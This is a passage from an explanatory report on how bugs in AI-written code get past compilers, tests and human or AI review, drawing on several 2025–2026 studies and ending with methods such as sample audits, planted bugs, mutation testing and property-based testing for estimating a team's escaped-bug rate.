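These figures are all associations. Faros had no comparison group, and because AI use generally rose over the two years, the quarters with the highest use were mostly the latest ones. Anything else that changed over that time, such as staff cuts or better recording of bugs, would look like an effect of AI. Faros also left out measures that had no statistically significant link to AI use, so changes make up a larger share of the report than they would of a full list. The data mostly describe people working with AI tools, since agents working independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests.

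More recent data from CircleCI, which sells a service for building and testing code, are more encouraging. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in the company's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), describes 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate on the main branch, the shared version of the code that other changes build on, had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were fixing broken main branches faster. But these runs detect only faults that stop a build or fail a test, so bugs that the tests miss could increase while the success rate improves.

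### What surveys add

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 annual report. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, writes in *DORA 2025* that AI use is associated with higher throughput, but often with lower stability. Throughput is how much a team delivers, and stability is how rarely its releases cause problems that need fixing. According to TechTarget, earlier surveys had also linked AI use to slower delivery, but the 2025 survey did not. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had little to gain from reporting lower stability.

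DORA's main conclusion is that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong teams benefit and struggling ones get worse (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). A May 2026 DORA report repeats this view, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Faros disputes this, reporting that quality fell just as much in organisations with strong engineering practices.

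Faros argues that its data are better because surveys only record how developers feel. This is a fair criticism of developers' reports of their own speed, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But DORA and Faros agree that AI use is associated with more failures. They disagree about whether good practices protect against those failures, and neither a survey nor a comparison without a control group can settle that. Projects with instruction files had smaller increases, which fits DORA's view better, but this is also only an association.

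In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

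The 81% is the share of companies with at least one such incident, so it doesn't show that incidents have become more common. Honeycomb had 53 incidents in one quarter while AI helped write most of its new code. A company like that would almost certainly answer yes even if AI-written changes were safer than human-written ones.

The leaders also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. AI could raise the ratio of debugging time to coding time without adding any bugs, by reducing the time it takes to write code. For example, if engineers had previously spent 16.9 hours a week on each, debugging would have risen from 50% to 63% of the combined time, with no increase in the hours spent on it.

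## Why do some wrong changes pass review and tests?

GitHub Copilot once edited a test script in librealsense, Intel's software library for depth cameras. One line of the script paused the program for a fixed time, and Copilot replaced the number with a named constant:

```python
time.sleep(DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC)
```

Copilot never defined the constant `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, so the script crashed whenever it reached the line that used it. Liu and colleagues report in their study of AI-written commits that the fault stayed in the project for over three weeks before a maintainer added the definition, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC = 3`.

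The faulty line reads well because it follows good practice. Its named constant makes the purpose of the pause clearer than a bare `3` would. Python programmers usually write constants in capitals and define them near the top of the file. A review page normally shows only the changed lines and a few around them, so a reviewer would expect the definition to be out of view. To catch the fault, the reviewer had to notice that the definition was missing from the code outside that view.

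The fault got through because Python checks whether a constant exists only when it runs the line that uses it, as it does with functions. The message on the fix mentions a weekly automated run, so the script may have run only a few times in those three weeks.

Static analysis can still catch this fault easily. Pylint, which Liu and colleagues used to check Python code, reports undefined names without running the program. Other faults get past both the compiler and static analysis.

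### An error that disappears

Here is an invented Java function that adds up what a company's customers owe:

```java
static int unpaidCents(List<Path> invoices) {
    int total = 0;
    for (Path file : invoices) {
        try {
            total += Invoice.read(file).unpaidCents();
        } catch (IOException e) {
            log.warn("Skipping " + file);
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

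If the function can't read one of the files, it logs a warning, skips that invoice and returns a total that is too low. It doesn't crash, and a test with three readable invoices passes. The code even looks careful because it handles errors.

Java's compile-time checks may have led to this mistake. `Invoice.read` can fail with an `IOException`, and Java won't compile a function that ignores this possibility. Skipping the file is one of the easiest ways to make the code compile. Whether skipping it is a bug depends on how the rest of the program uses the total. A missing invoice is probably acceptable in a rough dashboard figure but not in the company's accounts. A reviewer who sees only this function can't tell which of them uses the total.

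Liu and colleagues found a similar case in ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages. Claude Code wrote code that loaded a data file and silently ignored any error. The maintainers fixed it within hours. Code that catches too many kinds of error was the most common warning in the study, with 41,374 cases. The study counts these as code smells, but some could hide real bugs.

### What developers report

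Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected faults that developers blamed on AI. They searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot", checked 914 matches by hand, and found that 230 fixed a fault in AI-written code. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model apologised or admitted a mistake, and found 453 exchanges about a real error. They then interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

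The faults fell into 87 types. In about 39% of the cases, the program behaved incorrectly, and in about a quarter, the code didn't build or used something that didn't exist, as in librealsense. The rest included hard-to-maintain code, wrong settings and poor tests.

The conversations mostly show mistakes that a programmer noticed before using the code, while the commits show mistakes that got into a project before anyone noticed them. The table converts some of the study's counts into percentages.

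| Share of cases with this fault (%) | Conversations | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong overall approach | 12 | 3 |
| Function or attribute that doesn't exist | 10 | 7 |
| Missing edge case | 6 | 6 |
| Right function, wrong parameters | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong condition | 1 | 5 |
| Too little error handling | 0.2 | 5 |
| Invented value, such as a checksum | 1 | 4 |

A wrong overall approach is four times as common in the conversations as in the commits. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong. Several smaller faults are more common in the commits. Both patterns fit the idea that people filter out obvious mistakes and let subtle ones through, but the numbers are small, and the conversations all come from ChatGPT while the commits involve several tools. Neither column measures how often AI code is wrong or includes bugs that nobody has noticed.

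Some of these faults are almost impossible to see by reading. In one project, Copilot updated the encryption library OpenSSL from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and changed the checksum, a long string of characters that the program uses to verify the download. The new checksum looked like a real one, but Copilot had invented it, so the program would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it.

In another case, Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks` where the program needed `selectChunks`. Both functions existed. In the commit message, the developer blamed Copilot "and my poor review skills", and explained that they had noticed something wrong with the call but misjudged what it was.

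Nineteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned subtle bugs that are hard to spot by simple inspection. Eight thought that many AI faults resemble human ones. The researchers recruited the interviewees through personal contacts, so the sample may not be typical.

### Do reviewers look less closely at AI-written code?

In a 2022 Stanford experiment, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant predated ChatGPT, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's. Two newer experiments tested whether reviewers behave differently when told that code came from AI.

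*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage had the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain any effect of the label.

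Participants spent more time looking at the labelled code, up to 60% more when it was complex. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between points, although these jumps tend to be shorter in close reading. The researchers had planted faults in the files but chose not to score who found them. In an earlier study they cite, reviewers who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft. Each reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. A note with the code gave the author's job level and whether the author had used AI. The information about AI use made no detectable difference to the ratings or the number of comments, but reviewers rated identical code as less readable and less secure when they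 thought a junior engineer had written it.

Nearly all the Microsoft participants used AI to write code, so they may have seen nothing unusual in the note. Some may also have missed it, as the researchers didn't check whether participants had noticed it. Some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs until the researchers required at least one.

These results don't support the idea that reviewers relax when they know code is AI-written. But both experiments tested the effect of a label, not of the code's style. Before AI tools, messy names and missing error handling often suggested that an author had been careless, so reviewers could check that code more closely. Models write tidy code even when it is wrong, so this clue is probably less useful now.

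They also didn't test fatigue, since each participant reviewed only four short pieces of code. A tired developer with 20 pull requests waiting may well read less carefully. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which large changes received less useful feedback, and AI use often goes with longer pull requests, as in the data from Faros.

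### Changes that nobody reviewed

Wrong changes can get through because nobody reviews them. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Another 23% had reviews only from other agents, and a person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

These figures probably overstate how much code people merge unread. A developer who asks an agent for a change may read the result and merge it without leaving a comment, especially in a small project with no other reviewers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that the share of agents' pull requests without a review had been falling, although it was still higher than for people's.

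*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower than the roughly 80% rate for other pull requests. A few heavy users may account for much of this difference, because it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, and the review rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents.

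When people do review AI-written code, they seem to discuss it at least as much as human-written code. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code needed more correction. Either way, a lack of review looks like a bigger problem than careless review.

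### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Tests, much like reviewers, miss faults that nobody thought to look for. A **plausible-but-wrong patch** is a change that passes the available tests and looks right but does not do what was asked. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) explains that tests can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All of the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

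In one task, the web framework Django had to send a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developers' fix converted the password with `str(passwd)`, while 25 of the agents' patches sent `passwd` unchanged. Both versions passed the original test because its password, "secret", is already text. The agents' version fails when the password is a number.

The researchers used GPT-5 to make the stronger tests in two stages. In an invented example, the original test for a function called `averageSale` checks that sales of 1,000 and 2,000 with a refund of 500 give an average of 1,500.

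In the first stage, the model reads the bug report and the developers' fix, then writes extra tests, such as one for a day without refunds. The researchers then find lines related to the fix that no test has run, and the model writes tests for those lines.

In the second stage, the model writes variants of the developers' fix that contain a subtle fault but still pass the original tests. One variant might set every refund in the array to zero before calculating the average. Three models vote on whether the variant is relevant to the bug report and whether it behaves differently from the real fix. If it does, and the new tests also miss the fault, the model writes a test to catch it. That test would check that the refunds in the array are unchanged.

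The first set of extra tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that hadn't run raised this to 198, and the second stage, which added the faulty variants, raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check the result that the fault changes. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, is therefore a weak sign of whether those tests would catch a bug.

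Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand. Forty-seven had wrong logic, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Most of the rest had mistakes with types or boundaries.

### When a stronger test is too strict

A stronger test can also reject a correct patch. Suppose the developers' version of `averageSale` stops with the message "No sales today" when there are no sales. A test that requires those exact words would reject a fix that reports "No sales found", even though the bug report didn't specify either message.

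Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found tests of this kind in 53, and corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks would reduce the count to 1,683, or about 15% of the patches.

Ordinary project tests can be too strict as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to set a standard for every valid solution. Valid solutions can differ from the developers' code, as 45 of 177 patches judged correct did in a study cited by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*.

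Sometimes the test set-up is at fault. Nafis looked at old test results for patches that exactly matched the developers' fix and so had to be correct. On the same set of Java bugs, the records listed 33.5% of GPT-4's matching patches as failures, compared with 2.5% for another model, RepairLLaMA. These false failures would have made GPT-4 look worse than it was.

SWE-ABS may test for some behaviour that the bug reports didn't ask for. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked 90 Django patches, 60 of which SWE-ABS had rejected. They decided that eight of the 60 were correct and that three patches SWE-ABS had accepted were wrong, which left 55 wrong patches. For 32 of these, an AI model judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour the failing test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six and judged most of the others unclear.

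So the 20% figure depends on how much an agent should do beyond what a request states. Someone reporting a wrong average wouldn't ask the programmer to leave the refunds alone, but a fix that deletes them is still a bad fix. But few people would call a patch wrong because it words an error message differently. Some of the rejected patches would cause problems in a real project, but the share is probably lower than 20%.

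### Would maintainers merge these patches?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who or what had written them. The main analysis covered patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The models ranged from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

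The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by this baseline, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

In the baseline, the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. This shows that reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch contains a bug.

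Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as long-winded code or failure to follow the project's standards. Others were because the patch didn't solve the problem or broke other code. METR's results therefore don't mean that half of the patches were wrong, and they aren't directly comparable with the 20% that failed the stronger tests.

The set-up was also harder on the agents than normal work, because each had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their changes after a review. But METR made it easier in another way by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The patches were short, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average, so these results are weak evidence of how well maintainers judge a 500-line change.

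METR found some evidence that newer models fail in less serious ways. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many more of the failures involved only code quality. Both models are now out of date.

### Can AI reviewers catch these faults?

AI reviewers could help with the volume of changes, and many teams already use them, including those at the company He and colleagues studied. Shen and colleagues tested such reviewers on their 90 Django patches. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the project and run their own tests, but couldn't see the official fix.

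| Model and effort | Wrong patches caught (%) | Correct patches rejected (%) | Cost per review (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 33 | 6 | 4.4 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 53 | 6 | 9.5 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 55 | 6 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 35 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 40 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 51 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 22 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 36 | 20 | 0.4 |
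| Haiku 5.5, high | 49 | 11 | 0.8 |

The best setting caught just over half of the wrong patches, which were hard cases because they had all passed the benchmark's tests. Raising the effort level helped all three models, though Opus gained almost nothing between medium and high. Haiku at high effort caught nearly as many wrong patches as Opus at medium for less than a tenth of the price, but it rejected more of the correct ones.

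What this means for a team depends on how many of its patches are wrong to begin with. If a share *w* of patches is wrong, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of these and rejects a share *f* of the correct ones, then the share of accepted patches that are wrong is

*w* × *m* / ( *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) )

Shen and colleagues use 16.7% for *w*, the share of passing Django patches that SWE-ABS rejects. The table applies this to 1,000 patches and Opus at high effort.

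| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 167 wrong patches | 76 | 91 |
| 833 correct patches | 785 | 48 |

The share of wrong patches falls from 16.7% before review to 8.8% among accepted patches, a useful improvement for 12 cents a patch. The reviewer rejects only 6% of correct patches, but these make up about a third of all rejections (48 of 139). If an agent automatically rewrites everything the reviewer rejects, it will change a lot of code that was already right.

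The detection rates have the same weakness as the SWE-ABS tests. If some of the 55 patches counted as wrong are acceptable, a reviewer was right to accept them. Excluding the 32 doubtful patches leaves only 23, too few to show clearly that high effort works better than low effort.

The models may also have remembered some of the official fixes from training. Opus could reproduce every line the fix added from the bug report alone for 38 of 67 reports. Remembering the fix didn't seem to help Opus, which accepted 71% of wrong patches when its reasoning relied on that memory and 46% otherwise, but those patches may have been harder to judge. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose coding tool relies on AI reviewers, though the results don't make such tools look especially good.

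A smaller experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) suggests that AI reviewers catch textbook bugs more reliably than bugs that require knowledge of a particular field. Claude repeatedly reviewed five Python functions with textbook bugs, such as stopping a loop one step too early, and found all five every time. For bugs that required field knowledge, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, Claude missed this error, raised a concern about sorting instead, and declared the function correct.

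Adding models from other companies gave the same range, so a second AI reviewer won't necessarily catch what the first one misses. More effort won't help either if the rule isn't in the code. For example, no reviewer could work out from `salesByDay` alone that a sale at 00:40 on Saturday belongs to Friday. A person or model with a written description of the rule would have a much better chance of catching the mistake.

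### Faster reviews in real projects

Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, covering the period from before AI reviewers to the current use of agents. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code. In projects that moved quickly to AI agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. Review time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

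These figures may exaggerate the gain in speed because they divide review time by the length of the change. If a review takes two days whether a change has 100 lines or 200, the longer change will seem to go through twice as fast. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes.

Review quality didn't improve along with speed. Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing explanations. They found at least one in 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people, and in 78% to 94% of those where AI was involved in the review.

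Most of the difference came from one warning sign, which is that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will show this sign. The study didn't measure how many bugs got through, so the difference doesn't show that AI reviewers miss more of them.

In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. These are only impressions, though, and the survey found no sign that using AI for reviews had solved the problem of having too many changes to review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that conversations in which people review human-written code lead to related code changes more often than conversations involving AI agents.

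People may stop checking the code themselves. In the faster kinds of review that Zhong and colleagues identified, an agent usually posted a summary of the change and a person replied with one short comment. After an agent summarised one bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix.

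## How can a team measure the risk in its own code?

A team can estimate its own bug rate with a simple model and careful checking of its changes. Published bug rates are a poor guide for any one team because its languages, tests and reviewers will differ from those in the studies.

### A model of escaped bugs

To estimate its escaped bugs, a team multiplies the number introduced by the share that each check misses:

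escaped bugs = changes × chance that a change has a bug × share missed by the compiler × share missed by the tests × share missed by review

A hypothetical team makes 400 changes a month, and 10% of them contain a bug. The compiler catches 30% of the bugs, the tests catch 50% of those that remain, and reviewers catch 40% of the ones that get past the tests. The team then adopts coding agents and makes 800 changes a month. With twice as much to read, reviewers catch only 20% of the bugs that reach them.

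| Bugs per month | 400 changes | 800 changes, weaker review |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 40 | 80 |
| Left after the compiler | 28 | 56 |
| Left after the tests | 14 | 28 |
| Left after review (escaped) | 8.4 | 22.4 |

Escaped bugs rise 2.7-fold, from 8.4 to 22.4, although each change is no more likely to contain a bug than before. Of the 14 extra bugs, 8.4 come from doubling the number of changes and 5.6 from weaker review. To bring escaped bugs back down to 8.4 without improving review, the tests would have to catch 81% of the bugs that reach them instead of 50%.

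The team has to decide whether to count bugs from the first draft or from the pull request that an agent submits. Either works if every number in the formula uses the same starting point. If the team counts from the pull request, the compiler will catch almost nothing, and the chance of a bug will be well below that for a first draft.

### Checks that overlap

The catch rates depend on each other, because a bug that is easy for one check to catch is often easy for the next. In the first column of the table, 14 bugs get past the tests and reviewers catch 5.6 of them. If the team adds enough tests to catch 70% of the bugs that reach them, and reviewers still catch 40% of the rest, the model predicts that escaped bugs will fall from 8.4 to about 5.

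But if the new tests catch the same 5.6 bugs that reviewers used to catch, reviewers will find nothing and 8.4 bugs will still escape. The tests will save reviewers some work, but customers will run into as many bugs as before. The number that escape will probably be between 5 and 8.4, so once the tests are improved, the team should measure again how many bugs reviewers catch.

The overlap can be worse when the same model writes the code and the tests. An agent that assigns a sale at 00:40 to the new calendar day in `salesByDay` will probably expect the same date in its test, so the test will pass.

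### Adding severity

A count of escaped bugs gives a misspelled label the same weight as a double charge. Suppose 95% of the 8.4 bugs are minor and take three hours each, while 5% are serious and take 300 hours each, including the clean-up. The minor bugs then take 24 hours a month and the serious ones 126. The team has a serious bug about once every two and a half months, but these bugs account for 84% of the hours.

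It makes sense to run the model separately for different parts of the project, because bugs might be equally likely in payment code and internal reports but do very different amounts of harm. The team could then focus its limited review time where the risk is highest.

### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the number of escaped bugs is to audit a random sample of merged changes much more closely than a normal review would. An auditor might write tests for unusual inputs, look for later bug reports, and ask whoever requested the change whether it does what they wanted. To estimate the chance of a bug before the checks, the team would audit changes as first submitted.

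Finding no bugs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If auditors find none in *n* changes, the highest bug rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit of 100 changes finds no bugs, the upper limit on the escape rate is about 3%, or 12 escaped bugs a month for a team that makes 400 changes a month. The invented team's escape rate is 2.1% (8.4 ÷ 400), and it would still have a 12% chance of finding no bugs in a sample of 100. The calculation assumes that auditors find every bug. If they find only half, the limit doubles to about 6%.

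When bugs are rare, it is even harder to judge the checks themselves. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 20 have defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would lower a check's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

A team can get more information from the same effort by auditing a larger share of its risky changes and then weighting the results. Suppose 360 of the month's 400 changes are ordinary and 40 affect payments. The auditors check 50 of the ordinary changes and find one bug (2%), then check all 40 payment changes and find four (10%). Dividing the five bugs by the 90 changes checked gives 5.6%, which is too high because payment changes are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each rate by that group's share of the month's changes gives the correct estimate,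 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, or about 11 bugs a month.

### How many changes a comparison needs

Comparing two groups takes far more data than estimating one rate roughly. Suppose 10% of human-written changes have a bug and 15% of AI-written ones do. The number of changes needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

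Here 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If half of the team's 400 monthly changes are AI-written, auditors would need to check every change made over more than three months. At an hour per change, the audit would take 1,360 hours. Detecting a difference between 10% and 11% would take about 14,700 changes per group.

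Most teams therefore can't use an audit to detect whether their AI-written changes are slightly worse than their human-written ones. An audit can still show whether about 2% or 20% of their merged changes have bugs, which matters more for deciding how much checking to do.

Comparing two tools is easier, because the team can give both the same tasks. Jarmak recommends comparing the results task by task. Suppose both tools fail on 8% of tasks, only the first fails on another 2%, and only the second fails on another 7%. The failure rates are again 10% and 15%, but about 280 tasks are now enough to detect the difference, because differences in difficulty between tasks affect both tools equally.

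### Planting bugs to test the reviewers

An audit shows how many bugs got through review, but not how many bugs the reviewers had a chance to catch. To measure that, a team can plant known bugs in changes that are waiting for review, keep a private list of them, and block those changes from merging until someone has removed the planted bugs.

Suppose the team plants 20 bugs over two months and reviewers find 8, a catch rate of 40%. In the same period, they find 12 real bugs. If real bugs are as hard to find as planted ones, then

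real bugs that reached review ≈ 12 ÷ 0.40 = 30

and reviewers missed about 18 of them. With only 20 planted bugs, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22% to 61%, so reviewers could have missed anywhere from 8 to 43 real bugs.

The estimate depends just as much on the assumption that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones. Obvious planted bugs make review look better than it is. If reviewers catch only 25% of real bugs, the 12 they found imply a total of 48, of which they missed 36. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they know about the exercise, though running it without telling them could make them trust the team less.

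The best source of realistic bugs is probably the project's own history. The team can undo an old bug fix inside a new change, which puts a real mistake back into the code. Bugs that reviewers missed the first time are harder to spot than average, so the team should mix them with some that reviewers caught.

### Mutation testing

A team can measure how good its tests are with **mutation testing**, which uses software to plant bugs because planting them by hand is slow. The tool makes one small change to the code, such as replacing `+` with `-`, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have caught the bug. The tool then restores the code and tries another change.

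A test for the original `averageSale` might use sales of 1,000 and 2,000 and a refund of 500. If the tool replaces `sum += c` with `sum -= c`, the average becomes negative and the test fails. If it replaces `c > 0` with `c > 1`, the function ignores sales of one cent, but the test still passes, so the programmer should add a test with a one-cent sale. Replacing `c > 0` with `c >= 0` makes a difference only if the array contains a zero. If that never happens, no useful test can catch the change, so a score of 100% isn't a sensible target.

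In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used this method to measure how useful agents' own tests are. They took successful patches that 18 models had written for the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified and planted 1,962 faults in the changed code.

| Tests | Planted faults caught (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | 45.6 | 41.1–50.1 |
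| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1 | 63.7–72.5 |
| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1 | 73.6–80.5 |
| The benchmark's tests plus comparisons of behaviour | 84.7 | 82.0–87.2 |

The agents' tests were clearly useful. They did better than the existing tests, which is unsurprising because people wrote those before the fix and couldn't have checked its new behaviour. The agents' tests also caught 102 faults that the benchmark's tests missed, though all the patches had already passed the benchmark's tests. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably write worse tests, and the study doesn't measure this.

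Most agents wrote their tests after the fix. Only 8.7% of the patches with test changes had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. The share was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A test that has never failed may not check the reported problem, so a team could tell its agents to run each new test on the unfixed code first.

The 68.1% can't simply replace the 50% in the escaped-bug model, because planted faults are small edits to existing code, while a common fault in AI-written code is a missing case. For example, no edit to `averageSale` reveals that it lacks a check for days without sales. A mutation score is more useful for finding lines that the tests run but don't properly check, and for tracking whether the tests improve.

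Goel and colleagues also used a coarser version of the method, in which they removed each block of an agent's change in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could be removed without failing a test, compared with about 14% in developers' own patches. When they compared the program with and without these blocks, 89% of the blocks they checked did change its behaviour. If the tests pass without a block, a reviewer should find out whether it is unnecessary or untested.

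Deleting these blocks automatically is risky. When Goel and colleagues did so using only the tests an agent can see, they removed about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks they removed were needed. After the deletions, about 11% of the patches no longer solved their task.

### Generated tests also reject correct code

A test that catches many faults can still be a bad test if it also rejects working code. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tests written by agents did each. Agents wrote tests for 619 reported issues in ten programming languages, and the researchers ran these tests on 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones from other agents' attempts. The table shows five of the 12 agent set-ups. The last column is the share of tasks in which the tests failed on the old code and every wrong patch, and passed on the developers'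 fix and every other correct patch.

| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected (%) | Correct patches accepted (%) | Every verdict right (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 50.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7 | 62.2 | 7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9 | 66.8 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2 | 40.6 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1 | 76.5 | 5.5 |

The last column is a very strict measure because one wrong verdict fails a task, and each task has about 133 patches on average. The other two columns are more useful to a team. If 100 of its 1,000 patches are wrong, tests like those from Opus 5 would stop 86 of them but would also fail to approve 299 of the 900 correct ones. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 10% to 2.3%, but a team that discarded every patch the tests did not approve would lose a third of its correct ones.

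One task comes from the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a global setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The bug report mentioned neither the order nor the empty setting.

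The Caddy case also shows that some labels are debatable. A patch counts as wrong if it fails the official tests, even on a detail that nobody asked for. Lu and colleagues removed tasks with poor official tests, but some questionable details evidently remain. They also removed issues that all their trial set-ups could reproduce easily, so results on everyday bugs should be better.

A failed test written by an agent is a good reason to look at the code again, but it shouldn't block a change automatically. Someone who knows what the change is for should first decide whether the test is right.

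### Testing properties instead of examples

**Property-based testing** checks code against a rule that must hold for every input, whereas an ordinary test needs a person or a model to work out the right answer for each one. A tool such as Hypothesis, for Python, generates hundreds of inputs and, if one breaks the rule, simplifies it to make the fault easier to understand.

One rule for `averageSale` is that the average must lie between the smallest sale and the largest. Random inputs would soon include a day without sales, which crashes the function. If the tool generates very large numbers, it will also find a bug in the original code that none of the earlier tests would catch. Two sales of 1.5 billion cents add up to more than a Java `int` can hold, so the total wraps around and the average is negative. A rule that the function must leave its input unchanged would catch the version that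 overwrites refunds with zeros.

Models can help write the rules. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes CNnotator, a tool that asks a model to write rules for how a C function should handle memory. A testing tool then sets up memory to match the rules, runs the function and checks each step. If the check fails, the model revises the rules. A model that derives rules from faulty code may write the fault into them, so a person should read them.

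### Comparing old and new behaviour

When a change isn't supposed to alter what the program does, the team can use the old version's output as the correct answer. They run both versions on the same inputs and look at every difference. This suits refactoring, translation into another language and library upgrades.

Comparing the output of the old and new versions also helps with deliberate changes. For the breakfast-sales change to `TradingDay`, a comparison on last month's data would show the expected differences in the sales report and the unwanted ones in the payroll. However, a person has to decide which differences are intended, and the comparison won't show a fault that is in both versions.

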